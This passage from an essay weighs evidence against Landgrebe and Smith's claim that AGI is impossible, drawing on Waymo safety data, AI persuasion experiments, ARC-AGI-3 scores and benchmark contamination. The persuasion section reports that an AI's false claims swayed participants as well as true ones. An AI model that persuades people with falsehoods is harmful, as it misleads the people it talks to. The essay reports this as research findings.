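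He traces the mistake to $D$, which is at first the distribution of human behaviour. But the proof needs a method that works for every distribution a computer could efficiently sample from, and human behaviour is much more regular than an arbitrary distribution of that kind. For instance, chess players mostly make legal moves. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, and leaves open whether one could learn human behaviour. Rapaport makes a similar point about Landgrebe and Smith. Even if modelling complex systems is intractable in general, some of them may be easy to model, just as we can tell that certain programs will halt although no method can decide this for all programs.

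The brightness example also shows why regularity helps so much. Suppose a learner can ask whether any of the 256 brightness levels is labelled "dark" or "bright". If the labels follow no pattern, it has to ask about every level. But if it assumes that one of the 256 levels is a threshold, with every level from there upwards bright and every level below it dark, it can halve the possibilities with each question and finish after eight. Computer scientists call an assumption like this an inductive bias. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch journal of language and literature, on a talk by van Rooij says that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". In practice, every learning method makes some such assumptions.

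Guerzhoy considers a possible repair to the proof. People can follow complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message with a secret key, and a program given only the results might never learn to predict them. But another person couldn't predict them either, so the program's failure wouldn't be interesting. And if people wrote down their intermediate steps, the program might learn the procedure from those.

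Children learn to behave like people partly from examples, so at least one kind of learner has suitable biases. Evolution produced those biases, and engineers may never find equally good ones for a machine. Guerzhoy accepts this possibility and doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. But he argues, citing the philosopher David Hume, that whether learning from experience works is a contingent fact about the universe. Anyone who says it can't work therefore needs evidence about the universe as well as mathematics.

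## Do machines already cope with traffic, people and unfamiliar tasks?

The proves-too-much objection needs only people as its example, but evidence about machines tests the reply that only brains can cope without an adequate model. If a computer already copes with traffic or conversation about as well as people do, then either it does so without an adequate model, which means coping doesn't require one, or it has such a model, which means that building one for that task isn't impossible.

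### Driverless cars

San Francisco, where Landgrebe and Smith set their example of the pedestrian in the fog, now has driverless taxis. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs many of them. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and his colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison of its cars with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers used crash and mileage records to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

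| Type of crash | How many fewer Waymo's cars had |
|---|---|
| Any crash with a suspected serious injury or a death | 85% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at a junction | 96% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 92% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 82% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 82% |

Serious crashes are rare, so the first figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The study can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because road deaths are even rarer, at roughly one for every 80 million miles Americans drive. Insurance records agree with the crash data. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, the cars had 2 injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

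These cars do crash, and nobody has produced the mathematical proof of reliability that Landgrebe and Smith demand in their book. But on these roads the cars seem to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, which is the standard Rapaport proposes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*

Rapaport also expected new kinds of accident, and some have happened. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about six metres. In December 2025 a power cut darkened many of the city's traffic lights, and some Waymo cars blocked junctions while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Most human drivers would have handled both situations better. Landgrebe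 and Smith warn about such unusual combinations of events. The low crash rates suggest that these combinations are rare, but not that the cars can handle them well.

The comparison has other limits. Waymo's own employees carried it out. The company maps its cities in advance and has mostly avoided snow, and its cars stayed off motorways for most of these miles. Human brains also do some of the coping, through the remote staff. A defender can say that Waymo has made the surroundings more manageable, much as engineers keep a nuclear reactor within a narrow range of conditions.

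The streets are still full of pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, all of whom are complex systems. The software predicts a few paths each of them might take over the next several seconds, and revises its predictions many times a second. Like the dragonfly, it combines a limited forecast with frequent observation. If that is enough to drive at least as safely as people in four cities, unpredictable traffic doesn't make human-level driving impossible.

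### Persuading strangers

In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith pointed to chatbots that couldn't smoothly book a hotel room. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer chatbots on a harder task, political persuasion. In their main experiments, online participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI that tried to raise their rating, and rated the proposal again afterwards. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

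| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win cash prizes. Many of them later practised against the AI and studied what it would have said at each point in their old conversations. They then raised agreement by 9.7 points, which was 4.1 points less than the AI did.

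Much of the AI's lead came from how much and how fast it wrote. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters, give or take about 1.7 points. For Landgrebe and Smith's argument, this tie matters more than the win, because the AI matched expert humans without its advantage in length or speed.

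Conversations in which the AI made more checkable claims changed more minds. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were bad at noticing them. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore reply that the AI persuaded people by making a large number of claims, without understanding them. The experiments can't rule that out. But in their 2019 paper they said that machines couldn't hold a convincing conversation at all, and a machine that makes many claims still has to choose ones that are relevant to what the other person has just written.

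They could also reply that persuasion is an unusually simple kind of conversation because, like Go, it has a score. But the AI never saw the ratings during a conversation, so it couldn't use them to guide what it said any more than the debaters could.

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision four and a half months later. The AI's effect on political opinions lasted somewhat better. Five to ten months after the conversation, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

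The participants were all paid, and they all talked to strangers in writing. A doctor who has known a patient for years, or a friend talking in person, might do much better than the AI. These results don't show that machines handle people in general as well as people do.

### Games without instructions

Landgrebe and Smith put most weight on new situations. The benchmark in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is meant to test directly how well machines handle these. It consists of small computer games on a coloured grid, each with its own rules. The player isn't told the rules or the aim and has to work them out by trying things. The games leave out words, numbers and anything else that would reward general knowledge, and are designed so that random moves almost never win a level.

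The scoring rewards players who learn quickly. If a typical successful human needs $h$ moves to finish a level and the machine needs $a$, the machine scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. A machine that needs 20 moves where a person needs 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player has learned in earlier ones.

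When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. The table shows how quickly that changed. In the standard setup, the only things a model keeps between moves are the notes it has written. In the other setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses the older parts of a long session.

| Model | Standard setup | With reasoning kept and older material condensed |
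|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at release) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, in OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different setups and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. In the setup that produced the 99.9%, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, which was higher than its best score in the standard setup.

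So 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' standard scores, though the 99.9% may still be legitimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all of a company's customers and weren't developed for this test. The second setup is arguably closer to how people play, since a person doesn't forget every unwritten thought between moves.

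ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that in the second setup Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median number of moves among people who finished the level. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve every game therefore doesn't imply that an ordinary person could solve them all.

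These results count against a prediction that Landgrebe and Smith made in October 2026. They expect tests built on fresh, held-out material to show that machines can't "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model processes.) The 55 games behind the official scores are private, and their designers deliberately made them unlike the public examples. But the games don't fully meet Landgrebe and Smith's description, which also requires the material to be non-ergodic and continually renewed.

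The results don't count against the impossibility premise. Astra's notes recorded where the objects were, what rules they followed and which moves to make in what order, so it succeeded by building a model. It could do this because the games follow fixed rules, and Landgrebe and Smith would presumably call them logic systems. ARC Prize says that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is an AGI.

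Some of the progress may also come from companies training their newer models on similar games once the format was public, even without seeing the private ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a separate private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. When one of these games combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. That is some evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's view that machines do well mainly on what resembles their training.

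### What Landgrebe and Smith say about test scores

Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 criticism of benchmarks begins with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff checked 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The staff also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23% on a harder set that includes private code when it came out, while similar models scored over 70% on the old set. Landgrebe and Smith accept that some of this gap reflects the greater difficulty.

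Memorised answers make the score too high, but many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes it too low. The audit therefore shows that the score was unreliable, but gives less support to the idea that the models were less capable than it suggested.

Landgrebe and Smith make similar complaints about other tests. Some models could guess a hidden option in a multiple-choice question, which suggests they had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no reliable way to detect this kind of prior exposure in all cases. When one model marks another's answers, it tends to favour long ones and to be influenced by citations and formatting. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that such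 rankings measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user, not how well a model does in long tasks with real consequences.

Landgrebe and Smith trace all this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They add that a fixed test samples a fixed distribution, so a high score can't show that a model will cope when the distribution shifts. The table is a reconstruction of how these criticisms apply to the three cases above, which Landgrebe and Smith don't discuss.

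| Criticism | Driverless cars | Persuasion | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has seen the answers. | No. There is no answer sheet for a street. | Hardly. The model had probably read the arguments, but it hadn't met the person. | Possibly. The scored games are private, but companies can train on similar ones. |
| The test items are faulty. | Slightly. The human crash rate is an estimate. | No. Participants reported their own opinions. | Hardly. People solved every game. |
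| The judges reward style. | No. | Yes, if someone takes persuasiveness as a sign of knowledge. | No. The player either finishes the level or doesn't. |
| The measure has become a target (Goodhart's law). | Possibly. A company could keep to easy routes or make its cars so cautious that they block traffic. | Somewhat. The researchers gave the AI a strategy that had worked well in earlier tests. | Yes. Companies compete for the top score. |
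| The test has a fixed distribution. | Partly. Streets change from day to day, but the cars stay in a few cities. | Partly. Each person was different, but there were only ten policies. | Yes. All the games share one format. |

The criticisms weaken the evidence from ARC-AGI-3 most and the evidence from driverless cars least, because the cars are doing the real job rather than a test that stands in for it.

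They write that the failures of benchmarks do not vindicate their thesis, because a faulty test shows only that the test can't reveal whether the ability is there. They also grant that models keep making measurable, though more modest, progress on tests that resist contamination. On their account, the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines without providing evidence that it is impossible. This is fair, and it means that their case for impossibility has to rest on the argument about models.

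### Bounded tasks and general intelligence

Better evidence for Landgrebe and Smith comes from work that has no fixed rules and no obvious score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail, and human researchers also produce much work that their colleagues reject. Still, Landgrebe and Smith would expect agents to manage the engineering, where a computer can check whether something works, and to fail when the work needs a researcher's judgement.

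Claude Opus 4.6 is an even clearer example of how generalising from one success can lead people to badly overestimate a system. It could out-argue debating champions and was consistently the most persuasive model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinions, but it scored only 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that members of the public had solved on their first attempt. Later models do far better at the games.

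A human waiter can drive home after work, calm an angry neighbour and learn a new card game. Waymo's cars can do only the first, and pointing to other machines that can each do one of the others doesn't show that a single system could do all three. Landgrebe and Smith go further and argue that partial models will never be enough, because intelligent behaviour requires the whole brain to work properly. Their evidence is that drugs and diseases can impair thinking by disrupting only part of the brain. This shows how much a human brain depends on its parts, but it doesn't show that a machine of a different design would need the same ones.

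Nobody has yet shown that one machine can cope with the whole range of situations that people deal with, as AGI requires. But Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex surroundings would also rule out competence in single domains such as city driving, where machines have begun to achieve it.
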